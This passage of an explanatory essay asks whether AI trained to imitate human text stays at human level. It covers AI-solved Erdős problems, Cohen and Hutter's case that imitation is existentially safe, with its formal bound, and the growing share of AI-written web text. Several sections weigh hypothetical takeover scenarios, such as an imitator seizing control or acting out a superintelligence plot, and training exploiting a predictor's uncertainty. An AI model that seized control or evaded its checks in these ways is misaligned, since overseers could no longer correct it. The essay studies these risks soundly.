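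After interviewing Sutton that autumn, Dwarkesh Patel accepted most of this but argued that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. AlphaGo started from human games and AlphaGo Zero did not, and both became stronger than any person, so the human games were unnecessary but didn't limit AlphaGo to human ability. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compared text prediction to a crude form of evolution. Animals begin life with abilities that evolved, and a language model needs some starting point too, since random attempts at a hard mathematics problem would almost never earn a reward.

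Silver and Sutton's argument also overlooks that much human text records events rather than opinions. A network could learn things from such records that none of the writers knew, as with the villagers' weather diaries, yet never state them when it writes as one of them. Rewarding correct results encourages the network to use this knowledge openly.

### How far does the training carry over?

In November 2025, Sutskever, who had argued in 2023 that prediction could surpass people, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said they do well on very hard tests but fail at ordinary work. His example was a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

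Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever thinks that models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose reinforcement-learning tasks with published tests in mind, which would help explain why models do better on tests than in practical use.

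Sutskever didn't expect more prediction to close the gap between how well models and people generalize. The supply of text is finite, and he doubted that training at a hundred times the scale would transform everything. A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that the models make. Sutskever has a stake in this claim, because he runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that is looking for a different approach. If he is right, his earlier argument is weaker, because working out what a person wiser than any in the data would say takes the kind of generalization he finds lacking.

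If reinforcement learning generalizes poorly, it would also help a model surpass its authors one subject at a time, starting with subjects where a program can check the results.

### Open mathematical problems

Mathematics is one of those subjects, and in 2026 AI systems solved mathematical problems that no person had solved. In January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, together resolved problem 728 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. They produced a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. More solutions followed during the year.

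These results refute the simplest version of the claim that authors set the limit, because the systems started from human text and produced proofs that no human had written. But the results don't show that prediction alone can do this. GPT-5.2 Pro had gone through reinforcement learning and reasoned at length before it answered, and Aristotle worked with a proof checker. If part of a system's training text came from other AI systems, as with AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, people weren't the text's only authors.

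A checker makes it especially hard to judge a model by its proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. With a reliable checker and 30,000 attempts, the system has a 95% chance of finding one. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts has the same chance after about 60. Both systems would announce the same theorem, though the second model is 500 times as likely to produce a correct proof on each attempt. Readers can tell the models apart only if the announcement includes the number of attempts. The number of problems tried matters for the same reason.

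An open problem can also be easier than it sounds. Some have stayed open because few mathematicians worked on them, and some because nobody had combined two known results. A model that has read both results could combine them without being a better mathematician than their authors. Other problems turn out to have been solved already. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had done a useful search, finding solutions that people had already published and that the owner of the Erdős Problems website didn't know about.

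Researchers could measure what prediction contributed to a new proof by giving the base model the same checker and the same number of attempts as the finished system. If the base model also found the proof, reinforcement learning would have mainly saved computing time. If it never came close, reinforcement learning would have supplied something that the human text had not.

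## Can a designer rely on an imitator staying at human level?

Some proposals for safe AI rely on an imitator staying at human level, because a system that does roughly what its human sources would do should be no more dangerous than they are. The simplest such system is the "copycat" in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, which predicts what its user would do and does that. A person is never in an AI's situation, so the essay imagines the user operating the AI by remote control, which gives the copycat something definite to predict. The essay argues that the idea is more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed.

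Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation at greater length in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They mainly argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person, while training pushes a predictor towards imitations that nobody could tell from a real person.

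Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments against this view. For example, David Krueger worried in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a competent imitator of human decisions would recover the planning process behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the worry, "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a person would", so a network might learn the simpler rule and pursue the goal ruthlessly. They reply that the network has to fit all its training data, and even very careful human work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result.

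Conjecture, an AI safety company, wants the same limit but doesn't trust training on human text to provide it. Its 2023 proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, aims for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would build them from parts they understand, so they could predict each system's abilities and keep them within the human range. Such a system could then replace a person in any organisation without much changing. Conjecture regards large, general models that nobody understands as intrinsically dangerous, and its website now describes building AI from components and using language models sparingly.

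Conjecture wants human-level systems because, it says, people have long experience of keeping such systems safe. One commenter disputed this, pointing out that people don't seem to know how to build a corporation whose leaders behave well. Conjecture itself says its systems wouldn't prevent misuse and shouldn't be left unsupervised.

### The formal bound

Cohen and Hutter's paper gives a verbal argument, but an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), has a proof. Its imitator starts with a list of possible models of the human, each with a weight. As it watches the human act, it shifts weight to the models that best predicted the actions. At each step it consults only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that model and all heavier ones. The imitator takes each action with the lowest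 probability that any leading model assigns to that action. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the human decide.

In a toy example, an employee of a travel agency chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. At one point the employee's true probability of choosing a certain kind of restaurant was 22%. The leading models gave it between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest of these, 11%. Over 20 runs of about 12,000 requests each, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

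The theorem concerns any bad event that could happen within t steps. Let p be its probability if the human acted throughout, A the number of possible actions, and w the weight that the true model of the human had at the start. Then:

P(bad event with the imitator) ≤ t²s / (log x − 3 log log(1 + x^(1/3)))³

where s = A(24/w + 12)/α³ and x = t²s/(27p). As p shrinks, x grows and the bound falls towards zero. So if the human would almost never cause a disaster, the imitator is unlikely to cause it either.

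However, the bound falls very slowly. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, a starting weight of 10% and an α of 0.1%, t²s is about 5 × 10^17. Using natural logarithms, the bound stays above 1, where it rules nothing out, unless p is smaller than about one in 10^345,000, which nobody could know about a person. The bound also covers only runs in which the true model stays among the leaders, and with these figures up to 1% of runs could fall outside it. Lowering α shrinks that 1% but makes s much larger. This is a worst case, and the toy imitator did far better, but a designer couldn't get a usable safety figure from the theorem.

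It also rests on assumptions that are hard to meet:

- The list must include a model that matches the human exactly. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many real settings.
- The world must respond to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it.
- The designer must set α below w without knowing w.
- The human must stay available to answer questions, though the imitator asks less and less often.

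A language model has no such list and no built-in step that passes a decision to a person when it is unsure. This matters because developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to a text predictor while penalising it for straying too far from the original. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that this safeguard can fail. A predictor that is unsure what people would do has to give some probability to things they would never do, and the further training can exploit that. The paper's remedy is to use an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

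### Situations that no human has been in

Two models of a person can both fit everything the person has ever done, yet predict different behaviour if that person controlled a country's power stations or had 10,000 copies working at once. No record of the person's past behaviour can show which model is right. The imitator in the proof would detect the difference and query the person, but a language model continues the text. What it writes then depends on how the network generalises, as it does when a prompt describes an author who never existed.

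This weakens Cohen and Hutter's point that no human has ever controlled humanity. Because no one has, nobody knows how people would behave with that much power. It is also unclear whether people have refrained from taking control or have simply been unable to. If inability is a large part of the reason, the argument holds only while the imitator's ability is close to a person's.

Cohen and Hutter also consider the objection that a network might decide it is writing a story about a superintelligence and then act out the plot. They reply that the story's human author wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so a network imitating that author wouldn't produce a working plan either. Again, this is right for a network that knows no more than the author, but one that knew more might fill the gaps in the plot with steps that work.

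Conjecture is more cautious about the benefits of human-likeness. In its view, the advantage is that people know roughly which conditions human thinking can handle, and that advantage disappears once an imitator is outside those conditions. It doesn't expect human thinking to hold up unusually well under strange conditions.

### A limit that holds and a limit that rises

Suppose a designer tests an imitator and finds that it performs at about the level of a good human professional. The result doesn't show whether the limit comes from the people who wrote the training text or from the model's own ability. If it comes from the writers, it will still hold for a model a hundred times larger. If it comes from the model's ability, the next model will probably exceed it, so the designer has to test each new model.

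It is hard to tell whether the chess networks with capped ratings were limited by the players they imitated or by their own ability, because all three were the same size and ended up near 1500.

A perfect imitator provably scores only the average of its authors, and a larger model comes closer to perfect imitation. But a designer who lowers the temperature, asks for a stronger author, or checks many answers and keeps the best can no longer rely on that limit, and a larger model has more ability for these methods to bring out.

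Hubinger and colleagues see no reason to expect a system trained purely to imitate people to exceed the people it copies, and they count this as an advantage of prediction. A model that predicts what people would do under new conditions might produce work that no human in its data could, though they argue that it would still be limited to what some conceivable human could do. That limit is much looser than the ability of the best human so far, and nobody knows where it lies.

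### When some of the authors are AI systems

The argument from imitation also assumes that people wrote the text, but AI writes or edits a growing share of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of the pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Among pages only in English, the share was 32.8%. The overall share was growing by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year in 2023 and 2024. It was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

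Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* and found clear signs of AI writing on only 10% of English pages in July 2026. They reported the share of pages that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for the detectors' false positives and false negatives. These differences may explain much of the gap, but they also show how uncertain the figure is.

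Estimates for new pages are closer together. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues studied new websites up to May 2025 in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026), and their figure was about 35%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The company Graphite classified around half of new English-language articles since early 2025 as mainly AI-written, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). All these figures are shares of pages, so the share of AI text in a particular training set could be higher or lower.

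Developers' public accounts give little sign that they remove AI-written text from their training data. DeepSeek says it put no synthetic data into the initial training of its V3 model, but Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes its admission that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports deliberately adding large amounts of synthetic text to a training set of 20.7 trillion tokens. The web-page filters it describes look for low quality, repetition and prohibited content. *SynthSentry* (2026) proposes a way to score a collection for AI text before training, and presumes that any large crawl is contaminated to an unknown degree.

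If an AI system writes better proofs than any mathematician and developers train a model on them, the best author in the data is no longer human, so even a limit set by the authors is above human level. AI text doesn't necessarily make a model more capable, though. Models trained repeatedly on their own output tend to lose rare but valid cases, and much AI text on the web is advertising or filler.

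The effect of AI-written training data on a predictor's behaviour may matter more. Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor has no reason to prefer a strange explanation of its data to the true one, which is that people on Earth produced it. But the true explanation for a growing share of the data is that AI systems produced it. Many of those systems were trained with reinforcement learning, which Cohen and Hutter consider far more dangerous than imitation. A model that faithfully imitates text from those systems is imitating the kind of system the argument was meant to exclude.

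A designer could avoid the problem by training the model only on text from before late 2022, when AI writing was rare. The model would know nothing about later events, and misdated pages would still let in some newer text.

### Training on authors below a known level

A designer can test which limit applies by hiding the better authors. Chess is the easiest place to start, because the ratings say how good each author was. The designer trains networks of several sizes on games between players rated up to 1000, and networks of the same sizes on games with no cap. Each network then plays at several temperatures, and with prompts that give a rating, including ratings far above 1000. The networks without a cap show what each size is able to learn. These invented ratings show the best results that two different outcomes might produce:

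| Network size (parameters) | No cap on training games | Cap of 1000, authors set the limit | Cap of 1000, competence sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 1600 | 1450 | 1450 |
| 200 million | 1900 | 1490 | 1700 |
| 800 million | 2200 | 1500 | 1950 |

If the authors set the limit, larger networks gain almost nothing once they have learned what weak players' games can teach, even though the same networks learn much more from better games. The networks play better than any of their authors whether the limit comes from the authors or from the networks' own ability, so the designer should check whether their lead keeps growing with network size. Zhang and colleagues ran part of this test when they varied the cap and the temperature, but they used only one size of network.

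The same design could work for language. A designer could take a small language model whose exam scores are known, have it write all the training text, and train larger models on that text alone.

A reassuring result would still leave several gaps. Some accounts rated under 1000 belong to strong players or to people using an engine, so the training data might include stronger play despite the cap. The prompts might also fail to bring out an ability the network has learned, as happened with Maia-2 at its low rating settings. Somebody could later bring it out with a better prompt or a little more training. The result might not carry over to skills such as persuasion or hacking, which have no agreed rating. The test also would not show how a network behaves in situations unlike any in its training data, because every test game would still be chess.

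### Is slightly above human safe enough?

Defenders of imitation can accept that a model will exceed its authors but argue that a modest excess is still safe. A chess network rated 500 points above the players it learned from still has the same goal they had. Causing a catastrophe would take far more ability than that, and an aim that very few people have.

A low temperature may even make misbehavior rarer. Suppose one person in 1,000 would misuse a stolen password and the rest would report it. An imitator that makes this choice in one step would misuse the password once in 1,000 times at temperature 1 and about once in a million times at temperature 0.5.

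That depends on how often people use the system and who uses it. If one in a thousand people in a population would misuse a password, a perfect imitator of that population at temperature 1 would misuse it about 1,000 times in a million runs, even though it is no worse than people are. A low temperature can make misuse rarer, but a criminal can undo that benefit by writing a prompt that makes a criminal author likely.

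A designer who relies on an imitator also needs its advantage over humans to stay modest in every dangerous skill at once. Conjecture points out that laws and institutions are based on the assumption that everyone they deal with has roughly human abilities. Thousands of copies of a model slightly better than the best human at law, programming and persuasion would strain that assumption, even if no single skill looked alarming.

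Finally, the reply covers only a system that still imitates. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict systems trained to plan over the long term and to treat imitators more lightly. A developer who trains an imitator further to achieve results moves it towards the restricted group.
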